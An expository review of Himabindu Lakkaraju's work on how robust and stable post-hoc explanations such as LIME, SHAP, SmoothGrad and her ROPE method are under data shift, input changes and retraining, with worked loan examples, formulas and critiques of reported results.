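# Himabindu Lakkaraju on the robustness and stability of post-hoc explanations

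## What post-hoc explanations are and how they can change

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour that a separate method produces after the model has finished training. People want these explanations for *black boxes*, models whose workings their users cannot inspect or follow. A neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, for example, turns facts about a person into a score through more arithmetic than anyone can follow, and a vendor may also keep the arithmetic secret. Since 2017, a number of papers have found that explanations of black boxes can change considerably when circumstances change trivially, which raises the question of how far people should rely on them.

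Himabindu Lakkaraju is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Harvard, with a joint appointment in the business school and the computer science department. Much of her work from 2019 to 2023 examines whether people can rely on post-hoc explanations, using small models and mostly tabular data (rows of recorded facts such as age, income or prior arrests).

These models inform decisions made by people, such as judges setting bail, lenders weighing applications and doctors making diagnoses. Lakkaraju had already studied judges' bail decisions with four co-authors in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani argue that decision makers need to understand a model well enough to diagnose its errors and biases and to judge when to use it. In *Bringing Order to Chaos*, the slides of a 2023 talk, Lakkaraju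 gives the example of a doctor who has good reason to disregard a model's prediction of a patient's COVID risk after learning that it was based on the day and time of the appointment.

One can avoid post-hoc explanations by building a model simple enough to read, and Lakkaraju has worked on such models too. But simple models are sometimes less accurate, and sometimes users can't choose the model because they only have access to someone else's proprietary system.

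### Explaining one loan decision

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 0.71 probability of default, and the bank rejects anyone above 0.5. The applicant has a low income, a middling credit score, two open loans and eight months in their current job. From the probability alone, the applicant can't tell what to change, and the loan officer can't check how the model reached it. A *feature attribution* helps by scoring how much each input feature, such as income or credit score, influenced the prediction.

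Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used way of getting such scores. LIME needs to run inputs through the model but doesn't need access to its internals. In the loan example, it would make a few thousand altered copies of the application, each keeping a random selection of the applicant's entries and replacing the others. It would run every copy through the bank's model and record the probability the model returns. It would then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the real application. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

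In symbols, write $f$ for the black box, $x$ for the real application, $z$ for an altered copy, and $z'$ for the list of ones and zeros recording which entries the copy kept. LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. There is one further condition: $g$ may use at most $K$ features, since nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of terms. The procedure first selects the $K$ features with the lasso (a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero) and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

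With $K = 3$, the result for the applicant might be a baseline of 0.30, plus 0.22 for income, 0.12 for credit score and 0.05 for open loans, with time in the job dropped. These add up to 0.69 rather than the black box's 0.71, because a straight line fitted to a neighbourhood need not pass exactly through the point in the middle. The loan officer concludes that the prediction is mainly due to income.

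Explanations of this kind can expose faults that a model's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on data it had not seen in training. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

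SHAP is one of three other methods that recur in Lakkaraju's experiments. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It reveals the applicant's features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. The resulting scores and a baseline sum exactly to the prediction. Kernel SHAP, the version for black-box models, estimates these averages with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's, but with weights derived from game theory.

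*Input gradients* are the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each feature. For example, the gradient for income is the rate at which the predicted risk changes with a small change in income. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input.

### Local and global explanations, and fidelity

All four methods give *local* explanations, which each cover a single prediction. A *global* explanation summarises the model's behaviour over all its inputs, typically as a short set of rules or one simple equation. Lakkaraju's slides include a global explanation of a diagnostic model that predicts women are sick if their ID number is above 200, and whose rule for men depends on colds and coughs. A reviewer who saw this explanation would refuse to approve the model. MUSE, one of Lakkaraju's earlier methods, produces global explanations. Local and global explanations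 of one model can differ without either being wrong because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature that is very important across the whole model may be irrelevant near a particular input, and vice versa.

A set of rules can make predictions of its own, and this gives a way to check it. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the explanation, used as a model, predicts the same as the black box. With $E$ for the explanation, $B$ for the black box and $p$ for the population from which the inputs come, it is

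$$\text{fidelity}_p(E) = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\bigl[E(x) = B(x)\bigr].$$

If a bank tries a set of rules on 1,000 past applications and the rules match the model's output on 930, their fidelity is 0.93. Fidelity measures agreement with the model, not with the truth, so a faithful explanation of a bad model should reproduce its mistakes. It is always measured on some population, denoted by the subscript $p$, and an explanation can have high fidelity on one population while naming entirely the wrong features.

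### Four things that can change

The loan officer's "mainly the income" depends on four things, and a change in any of them can undermine it.

Changing the input is one way to change an explanation. If another applicant earns ten dollars a month more and is otherwise identical, the model's prediction hardly changes, but the explanation's scores may.

An explanation's fidelity can also change when the population of inputs changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to the bank. Suppose the model refuses people on credit score alone, and low scores and low incomes always go together among the bank's present customers. The explanation "it refuses people with low incomes" then has a fidelity of 1, even though the model doesn't use income. Now suppose the bank opens in a city where score and income are unrelated, and where half the applicants have low scores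 and half have low incomes. The explanation and the model agree only on the quarter of applicants who are low on both and the quarter who are low on neither, so fidelity falls to 0.5. The model and the wording of the explanation are unchanged, but the correlation that made a false explanation look true no longer holds.

A third source of change is the method's own random sampling. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", since distant copies carry little weight, but later tests were less favourable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes experiments that ran LIME 100 times on each of several fixed inputs and counted how often each feature appeared in the explanation. On synthetic data, where the experimenters knew the right answer,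 the chosen features were not always the ones that mattered locally. In one case, shrinking the neighbourhood from which LIME drew its copies by a factor of ten recovered much of the true signal, which suggests that the problem came partly from LIME's settings and not only from chance. *S-LIME* (2021), which offers a stabilised version of the method, reports that the instability is practically significant. Plain input gradients do not have this problem because they involve no sampling.

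Finally, the model may change, because banks retrain their models as new data arrive. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023), which Lakkaraju co-wrote, describes an applicant who hears that a low salary was the main reason for a bank's refusal and sets about earning more. Meanwhile the bank updates its model, and the credit score becomes the main reason. The applicant has wasted the effort, even though the explanation was correct when the bank gave it.

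### What "robust" and "stable" mean

Researchers use the two words for these properties inconsistently, as Meyer and colleagues remark in a footnote. Their own rule is to write "robustness" when the model stays fixed and "stability" when it changes. Yet the 2020 paper, with an author in common, calls explanations "unstable" when small changes to the input alter them, and keeps "robust" mostly for shifts in the population, though it also speaks of "adversarial robustness" to small changes in the input. A reader who moves between the papers can easily take a result about one property for a result about another. Three longer terms avoid this:

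- *Robustness to data shift*: an explanation keeps its fidelity when the population of inputs changes and the model does not.
- *Input stability*: nearly identical inputs to the same model get nearly identical explanations.
- *Stability under retraining*: an explanation stays much the same after the model's owner retrains it on slightly different data.

Sampling noise needs no term of its own here. It is a defect of the estimate, and a larger sample reduces it.

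The three properties are separate. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its input gradients have perfect input stability, but retraining can still change all of them. None of the three is enough to make an explanation good. For example, a method that gave every applicant the same list of scores would have perfect input stability, but its explanations would be worthless.

### What was known before 2020

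Most of the early evidence concerned input stability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned the idea into a number. For an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$, they searched the close neighbours $x'$ of $x$ for the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

that is, the most the explanation moves per unit of movement in the input. No particular value counts as good, so the measure serves only to compare methods. LIME and SHAP generally came out worse than methods based on gradients, but the gradient methods had failures of their own. In one case the search found an altered photograph of a dog that looked the same as the original to the human eye. An image classifier gave the same breed for both, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the two gradient maps looked remarkably different.

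That search looked for the worst neighbour, but random noise can also change an explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou tested both random and deliberately chosen changes on 512 photographs in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, presented at a conference in 2019). When they moved each pixel up or down at random by a small fixed amount, the label stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for all three gradient-based methods they tested. The maps looked less different than this figure suggests, because their overall shape changed little and the disturbance was mostly local. Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the maps far more.

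Ghorbani and colleagues add a caveat that also applies to later work. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one point, and after a small change to the input, it correctly measures the sensitivity at a different point. If the two measurements differ greatly, the network may be fragile even though the explanation method works correctly.

Neither paper was an attempt to build an explanation that would remain valid if the population of inputs changed. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani attempted this in 2020 with a method called ROPE (RObust Post hoc Explanations).

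## Explanations that hold when the data shift: the 2020 method

The bank example, where the explanation used income but the model used credit score, is a version of the example Lakkaraju and colleagues start from. Their black box depends only on its second feature, $B(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0]$, and their explanation depends only on the first, $E(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0]$. As with the bank, fidelity is 1 if the two features are perfectly correlated and 0.5 if they are independent standard normal variables.

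For normal variables with an intermediate correlation $\rho$, the fidelity is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives 0.95 at a correlation of 0.99, 0.86 at 0.9 and 0.67 at 0.5. Fidelity falls fastest when the correlation is near 1, so even a slight weakening of a strong correlation matters.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, had already shown that an explanation can hide what a reviewer most wants to find. Rules that never mention race can match a model that uses it, if the other features are enough to reconstruct race. Something similar happens when researchers use an open language model to stand in for a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models and found that those that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the input produced it. The gap between similarity in answers and similarity in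 how the input was used narrowed, and sometimes reversed, once the researchers took the correct answer into account.

More data from the original population can't distinguish $E$ from $B$, because they agree on all of it. But anyone who can query the black box can try inputs that the population doesn't contain, such as a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. ROPE relies on this, and on the fact that nobody has to label these inputs, since the black box's own output is the right answer.

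### The worst case over shifted populations

An ordinary global explanation minimises the average of some loss $\ell(E(x), B(x))$ over the population $p$. With a loss of 1 for each disagreement and 0 otherwise, that means maximising fidelity. ROPE instead considers a set $\Delta$ of shifts. For each shift $\delta$ in it, $p_\delta(x) = p(x - \delta)$ is the population in which every input has moved by the same vector $\delta$, as when everyone's income rises by 200 dollars a month. The best explanation is the one whose loss is smallest under the worst of these shifts:

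$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(E(x), B(x))\bigr].$$

This is hard to compute, so Lakkaraju and colleagues minimise an upper bound. Drawing $x$ from the shifted population is the same as drawing it from the original one and adding $\delta$, and therefore

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\bigl[\ell(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta))\bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta))\Bigr].$$

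The right side is at least as large as the left because it uses the worst shift for each input, rather than a single shift for the whole population.

The two-feature example shows how much the two sides can differ. Let $x_1 = x_2$ follow a standard normal distribution, and allow shifts that move one feature by at most 1. Moving $x_1$ up by 1 for every input makes $E$ and $B$ disagree wherever the original value was between $-1$ and 0, which is 34% of inputs. If each input can move separately, they disagree wherever the value was between $-1$ and 1, which is 68%. The correct explanation, $\mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0]$, has no error on either side, so optimizing either objective selects it over the false one, even though both explanations had equal fidelity on the original data.

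The upper bound's extra pessimism also lets it cover some shifts that the formal set excludes. A lemma in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), a paper on training classifiers with tampered data, shows that the input-by-input worst case equals the worst case over all populations reachable by moving each input by its own limited amount. Some of these populations have a weaker correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The formal set contains only shifts that move every input equally, which leave the correlation perfect, so it does not contain the change that motivated the method. The upper bound covers a mild form of that change, but full independence would require some inputs to move much further than the limit allows.

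### The choice of shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues reason that people who read an explanation want to know what happens when a handful of features change, for example whether a different gender would alter the decision. They therefore want $\Delta$ to contain the shifts that move at most $s_0$ features, each by at most $\delta_{\max}$:

$$\tilde\Delta = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le s_0,\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \delta_{\max}\}.$$

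This set isn't convex. With $s_0 = 1$, a shift may move income by one unit or credit score by one unit, but the shift halfway between them moves both by half a unit, which breaks the rule. So ROPE limits the total movement instead of the number of features:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le s_0,\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \delta_{\max}\}.$$

The new set is convex with flat sides. It contains all of the old set if $\delta_{\max}$ is at most 1, a condition that Lakkaraju and colleagues leave out. For larger $\delta_{\max}$, the limit on total movement would have to be $s_0\,\delta_{\max}$.

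An explanation that does well on this set also gets the effect of each single feature roughly right. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the loss is the absolute difference, and the upper bound is at most $\epsilon$. Change feature $i$ by an amount $c$ that $\Delta$ allows, and write $x'$ for the changed input. The change in the explanation's output differs from the change in the black box's output by

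$$\bigl(E(x') - E(x)\bigr) - \bigl(B(x') - B(x)\bigr) = \bigl(E(x') - B(x')\bigr) - \bigl(E(x) - B(x)\bigr).$$

Each bracket on the right is at most $\epsilon$ in size on average, because $\Delta$ includes both the change and no change at all. The difference is therefore at most $2\epsilon$ on average. If $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and a raise lowers the bank's predicted risk by 0.10, the explanation should show a fall of between about 0.04 and 0.16. Ordinary fidelity does not guarantee this, as the two-feature example shows. But the bound holds only on average over the population, so it can fail badly for a particular applicant, and it is of little use when $\epsilon$ is large. The experiments measure fidelity rather than $\epsilon$, so it is hard to know how tight the bound was in practice.

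### Fitting linear models and rule sets

For linear explanations, ROPE uses adversarial training, a technique developed to make classifiers resist tampered inputs. Each round draws an input $x$, looks for the shift that makes the explanation's loss largest, and adjusts the explanation's weights to reduce the loss at the shifted input. To find the shift, ROPE replaces the loss $J$ near $x$ with a linear approximation and maximises $\nabla_x J(x)^\top \delta$ over $\Delta$, which is a linear program. When $\delta_{\max} = 1$, the solution is to move the $s_0$ features with the steepest gradients by a full unit, each in the direction that raises the loss. The shifts used in training therefore change only a few features, even though the convex set permits many small changes.

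The loss depends on $x$ through both the black box and the explanation, so its gradient includes the black box's derivative. This is a problem because query access alone doesn't provide that derivative, and for a forest of decision trees it is zero almost everywhere. One could estimate the derivative from extra queries or treat the black box's output as fixed near $x$, but Lakkaraju and colleagues don't explain which they did.

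Rule sets have no gradient to follow, so ROPE draws $k$ random shifts in advance and takes the worst of them. It then picks at most $\alpha$ rules from a list of candidates, rewarding rules that cover many inputs and penalising disagreement with the black box. A rule such as "if income is below 2,000, refuse" is penalised for each input that meets its condition but gets a different answer from the black box under any sampled shift.

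Choosing the rules is a submodular problem, meaning that a new rule adds less coverage to a large set than to a small one. Finding an exact solution is impractical, but *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a local search with a guarantee, developed for an earlier method. The search starts with the best single rule and deletes or exchanges rules as long as the objective improves by a minimum proportion. It then repeats on the unused rules and keeps the best result. With ROPE's single constraint, the result reaches at least about a quarter of the best possible value. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof adds a constant to the objective to keep it positive, and if that constant is large, a quarter of the total may not be much.

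To keep the problem submodular, ROPE checks a rule's condition only on the unshifted input. Suppose the bank refuses exactly those applicants with incomes below 2,000, so that the rule above is a perfect explanation. An applicant earning 1,990 satisfies the condition. If the income shifts to 2,010, the bank accepts the applicant, and ROPE penalises the rule even though it no longer applies. ROPE therefore favours rules that stay away from the black box's decision boundaries, even when a rule that runs along the boundary would be exactly right.

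### Results on bail, school and health data

The main experiments used three datasets. The models predicted new crimes among 31,000 defendants on bail in two US states, on-time graduation among 19,000 students in two school districts, and diabetes among 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. Lakkaraju and colleagues built each explanation on data from one state, district or county and then measured its fidelity on data from the other.

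They compared ROPE with LIME, SHAP and MUSE. MUSE writes rules in two levels. The outer rules define a group, such as patients over 50, and the inner rules describe the model's behaviour within it. MUSE maximises both fidelity on the training data and several measures of simplicity. To turn LIME and SHAP into global explanations, they selected $K$ representative inputs and applied the nearest representative's local model to every other input. Some versions of ROPE used a single model for the whole population, and others used one model for each of $K$ clusters. The table gives fidelity for a five-layer neural network on the original data and then on the shifted data, with the relative drop in brackets.

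| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 (19%) | 0.68 → 0.57 (16%) | 0.81 → 0.69 (15%) |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 (13%) | 0.67 → 0.59 (12%) | 0.83 → 0.68 (18%) |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 (21%) | 0.66 → 0.51 (23%) | 0.79 → 0.61 (23%) |
| ROPE, one logistic model | 0.61 → 0.59 (3%) | 0.57 → 0.57 (0%) | 0.70 → 0.68 (3%) |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 (5%) | 0.65 → 0.63 (3%) | 0.73 → 0.69 (5%) |
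| ROPE, several logistic models | 0.79 → 0.74 (6%) | 0.70 → 0.69 (1%) | 0.82 → 0.76 (7%) |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 (6%) | 0.73 → 0.71 (3%) | 0.84 → 0.78 (7%) |

ROPE's fidelity fell by 0 to 7%, against 12 to 19% for LIME and SHAP and 21 to 23% for MUSE. The pattern was similar when the black box was a set of boosted trees, a random forest or a support vector machine. A weakness of the design is that the first number in each cell comes from the same data used to build the explanation, so part of the drop may be ordinary overfitting, which would also appear on new defendants from the same state. A held-out sample from the original population would have separated overfitting from the effect of the data shift.

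The experimenters used synthetic data to control the shifts more finely. Over 100 runs, they changed the correlations between normally distributed features and found that ROPE lost less than 10% of its fidelity, while MUSE lost the most, followed closely by LIME and SHAP. ROPE also did best when they changed means or variances instead, but LIME and SHAP were close. ROPE's performance under changes in correlation is encouraging because these lie outside its formal set of shifts. However, the labels in these datasets were random, so the networks had only noise to fit.

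An explanation can predict well on shifted data without identifying the right features, so the recovery test is perhaps more telling. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained readable models on the bail data, treated them as black boxes, built explanations from the shifted data, and compared those explanations with the original models. For a single logistic regression, the distance between the true and recovered coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE's single model, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the black box was a set of rules, ROPE's single rule set recovered 6.2 of the rules on average, and MUSE recovered 4.4. The explanation also needs a suitable form. When the black box was made of several regressions, the distance was 4.73 for ROPE's single logistic model, only slightly better than SHAP's 4.96, and 2.93 for ROPE's version with several models.

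The stability test used 5,000 synthetic inputs. The experimenters added a little random noise to each, kept the black box fixed, and rebuilt each explanation. ROPE's old and new explanations were 18 to 21% more similar than those of the other methods. This test comes closest to measuring input stability, but it compares global explanations before and after noise is added to the data, not the individual explanations that two similar applicants would receive.

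### Whether robustness costs fidelity

In their abstract, Lakkaraju and colleagues claim to make explanations more robust "without sacrificing their fidelity on the original data distribution". The results for the versions with several models mostly support this. The version with several rule sets has the highest fidelity in every column, before and after the shift. The version with several logistic models matches or beats the other methods except on the health data, where its fidelity before the shift is 0.82 and SHAP's is 0.83.

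The claim fails for the single models. On the bail data, the fidelity of ROPE's single logistic model falls only from 0.61 to 0.59, but LIME's is still 0.64 after a much larger fall, so a user in the second state would be better off with LIME. An explanation's fidelity can drop only slightly because it was low to begin with, and the fidelity of one that gave every defendant the same label might hardly drop at all. Fidelity on the shifted data therefore matters more than the percentage drop. The result also depends on the black box. When it is a support vector machine, ROPE's single logistic model falls from 0.81 to 0.79 on the bail data and LIME falls from 0.87 to 0.71, so the robust explanation is better.

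It is also unclear how much the worst-case objective contributes to the success of the multiple-model versions. Within one family of explanations, none can have a lower average loss on the original data than the one chosen to minimise it, so optimising for the worst case can at best match that result. If ROPE's rule sets beat the other methods on the original data, the advantage must come from something else, such as fitting a model to each cluster, or from imperfect optimisation of the other methods. The obvious check would be to run ROPE without the shifts, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

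### Shifts that the set leaves out

Real populations usually change because the mix of people changes, as when a bank gains many young customers, and rarely because everyone's features change slightly. If the explanation was wrong mainly about the young, its fidelity falls even though no individual's features have changed. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example with Californian house prices. A linear model fitted to a small neural network explained about 65% of the variance in the network's output for both the middle 80% of the income distribution and the highest tenth, but only 29% for the lowest tenth. The size of a shift is therefore not a good guide to how much fidelity falls.

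The two states in the bail data presumably also differ in their mix of defendants, and in many features at once. ROPE's good results there are evidence that the method works beyond what its guarantee covers. Yes-or-no features are a further problem because shifting them can produce impossible values. Subtracting 1 from a feature that is already 0 gives $-1$, and a shift of 0.3 in a person's gender has no meaning. An explanation fitted to the model's output on such inputs may use some of its limited capacity on cases that never occur.

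Enlarging $\Delta$ to include everything doesn't solve this. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), which Lakkaraju co-wrote, contains a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations. Let $d$ be the worst-case error, over all inputs, of the best explanation in a given family. However accurate an explanation from that family is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its maximum error is at least $d$. The proof extends a neighbourhood to include the input where the explanation's error is largest. For a single logistic model of a deep network, $d$ may be large, so someone has to decide which shifts to protect against. In ROPE, $s_0$ and $\delta_{\max}$ determine those shifts, but Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report the values they used.

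### Later methods

In *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2023), Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues object that ROPE considers only linear shifts, that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and that the method seems to suit mainly tabular data. Their alternative, LINEX, is a variant of LIME that borrows from invariant risk minimisation, a prediction method that keeps only relationships that hold across several environments. LINEX resamples LIME's altered copies into two or more sets and fits a linear model to each in turn, capping every coefficient. It fits each model to the error left by the others, and the sum of the models is the explanation.

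They prove what LINEX returns when there are two sets and the features are independent. If the sets separately give income coefficients of 0.22 and 0.15, LINEX returns the smaller, 0.15. If they give coefficients of $+0.05$ and $-0.04$ for time in the job, the two models' coefficients reach their caps in opposite directions and sum to zero. LINEX thus drops a feature whose direction of influence is uncertain, whereas LIME would report roughly the average. In 40 comparisons across tabular, image and text data, LINEX was significantly better in 21 and worse in 5, and it took about two and a half times as long to run as LIME. These tests compared explanations of nearby inputs. They did not check whether the explanations hold when the population shifts, although the idea behind LINEX came from the study of such shifts.

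Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, did test this, using wildlife photographs from different camera sites. Their explanations were heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. A fidelity score for the maps fell from 0.778 at familiar sites to 0.584 at new ones. For a model trained with invariant risk minimisation, the score fell less, from 0.612 to 0.520, but was lower at the new sites, much as happened with ROPE's single logistic model on the bail data. Their remedy changes the model itself. During training, they blend pairs of photographs of the same animal from different sites and require the explanation of the blend to match the blend of the explanations. This also raised accuracy at new sites from 46.1% to 53.0%. The method requires data from several sites and permission to retrain the model, and someone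 examining a vendor's finished model usually has neither.

Researchers have also studied this problem in explanations of a language model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe that activity as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that when the text changes, the directions the model uses rotate away from those in the dictionary. They rotate the dictionary back and refit it using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text, without changing the model. For a transcoder on GPT-2 with prompts designed to induce hallucinations, a score of how much the top features matter to the output rose from 0.737 to 0.963. For a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the same score rose only from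 0.789 to 0.794. Unlike ROPE, this method needs access to the model's internals and a sample of the new data, so it can repair an explanation after a shift but can't prepare one for an unseen population.

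## How far small changes to the input or the model alter an explanation

When a bank refuses an applicant, the applicant gets an explanation of that one decision. The explanation is of little use if a nearly identical applicant would get a very different one, or if it stops being true when the bank next updates its model. ROPE's stability test compared explanations of whole populations, so it doesn't show how often either problem affects explanations of single decisions.

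### Measuring change against the model's behaviour

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input stability by dividing the change in the explanation, from $e(x)$ to $e(x')$, by the change in the input, from $x$ to $x'$, where $x'$ is the nearby input that makes this ratio largest. If the explanation's scores for a loan applicant move by 0.06 when the applicant's rescaled income moves by 0.01, the ratio is 6. A method that reports the same scores on a scale twice as large gets a ratio of 12, which makes methods hard to compare. The ratio also doesn't account for how the model's behaviour changes between the two inputs.

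Lakkaraju and her co-authors object mainly to this last point in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). An explanation is supposed to describe the model, so it should change where the model's behaviour changes. They illustrate this with a small neural network that separates two rings of points. Some neighbours of a point receive the same label as the point, but the network's internal activations for them resemble those for the other class.

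Their three replacements all start from the relative change in the explanation, $\lVert (e(x) - e(x'))/e(x) \rVert$, with the division done feature by feature. They differ in what they divide it by:

- *Relative input stability* divides by the relative change in the input, $\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert$.
- *Relative representation stability* divides by the relative change in the model's internal activations, so it requires access to the model's internals.
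- *Relative output stability* divides by the absolute change in the logit, the model's raw score before it becomes a probability.

Each measure takes the worst case over neighbours with the same predicted label. High values mean instability, despite the names.

Suppose a 1% raise changes an applicant's score for income by 20% and leaves the other scores unchanged. The raise also lowers the logit by 0.5, which takes the predicted probability of default from 0.71 to 0.60. Relative input stability is 0.20/0.01 = 20, which suggests that the explanation is unstable. Relative output stability is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4, which takes into account that the model's output also changed considerably. If the logit had changed by only 0.001, relative output stability would have been 200. The two measures have different scales, so values should be compared only within the same measure.

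Relative changes also have a drawback, because they can make trivial differences look large. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has changed by 900%, but the difference is too small to matter to a loan officer.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including a control that assigned scores at random, on German credit records, bail records and US census incomes, using a logistic regression and a neural network. For each of 100 people per dataset, they generated 50 slightly altered copies and compared the explanations. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average.

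The three measures have the same numerator, and for any pair of neighbours, each measure's denominator is the same for every explanation method. So for a given applicant, switching measures can change how the methods rank only if it changes which neighbour counts as the worst. The representation and output measures are more useful for judging whether something in the model caused a particular change in an explanation.

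Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and ask whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels. Someone debugging the classifier probably wants them included, but someone who wants to learn about the object in the photograph doesn't, and may need an explanation that is more stable than the model itself. How stable an explanation should be therefore depends partly on its purpose.

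### The constant explanation

The worthless method that gives every applicant the same scores also gets a perfect result on the new measures, because the numerator is zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tests such a constant explanation on its Explanation Reliability Index, $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation. The constant explanation scored a perfect 1.0 for stability over time, but predictions made from its top-ranked features had an $R^2$ of about zero. Multiplying each feature by its gradient, a common method, had an $R^2$ of 0.87 but scored only 0.21 for stability, so anyone choosing by stability alone would have picked the constant explanation.

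Stability tests can detect explanations that are pure noise. On recordings of brain activity, random scores had a $\Delta$ of 7.1 when the experimenters added a little noise to the input, while no real method exceeded 1.0. But a good result rules out only this kind of failure, so a separate test is needed to check whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

### Why SmoothGrad is stable

SmoothGrad's results have a mathematical basis. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (a different Agarwal, though Lakkaraju is again a co-author), compared SmoothGrad with a simplified LIME for continuous features, which they call C-LIME. It draws altered copies $a$ of the input from a normal distribution centred on $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and fits an ordinary least-squares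 line to the model's outputs. It has no distance weights and no limit on the number of features. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradient over the same kind of copies. With unlimited copies, both give feature $i$ the score

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}.$$

For C-LIME, this is the usual formula for a regression slope, covariance divided by variance. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, by which this covariance equals $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_i$ when the variables are normal. Someone who can query a model but can't compute its gradients can therefore still obtain SmoothGrad's scores.

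A second theorem shows that the explanation is Lipschitz, meaning that the explanations of two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. The constant is $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the size of the model's largest gradient.

The published constant is too small, because the proof drops a factor of 2 when it converts between two measures of how far apart distributions are. The function $f(x) = |x|$ is a counterexample. Its gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but its SmoothGrad score changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. A constant of $G/\sigma$ is large enough, and it is still inversely proportional to $\sigma$.

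A larger $\sigma$ makes the explanation smoother by widening the neighbourhood it describes. Suppose income is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the predicted risk falls at a rate of 2 between incomes of 0 and 0.2 and is flat everywhere else. The table gives two applicants' scores for income.

| Applicant's income | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.1$ | SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ |
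|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (on the slope) | −2 | −1.37 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 (on the flat part) | 0 | −0.003 | −0.15 |

Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the safe constant from 20 to 2. It also gives the two applicants nearly the same score, although a small pay raise would help one of them greatly and the other not at all. The version with $\sigma = 1$ correctly describes how risk varies with income across most of the bank's customers, but an applicant would probably think it describes their own case.

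Agarwal and colleagues checked the theorems on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping records, using small neural networks. The two methods' explanations nearly matched with as few as 100 copies. SmoothGrad needed about 200 copies to give neighbouring inputs nearly identical explanations, and C-LIME needed more. With a limited number of copies, however, a smaller $\sigma$ gave steadier explanations. The Lipschitz bound doesn't predict this because it assumes unlimited copies and therefore no sampling noise.

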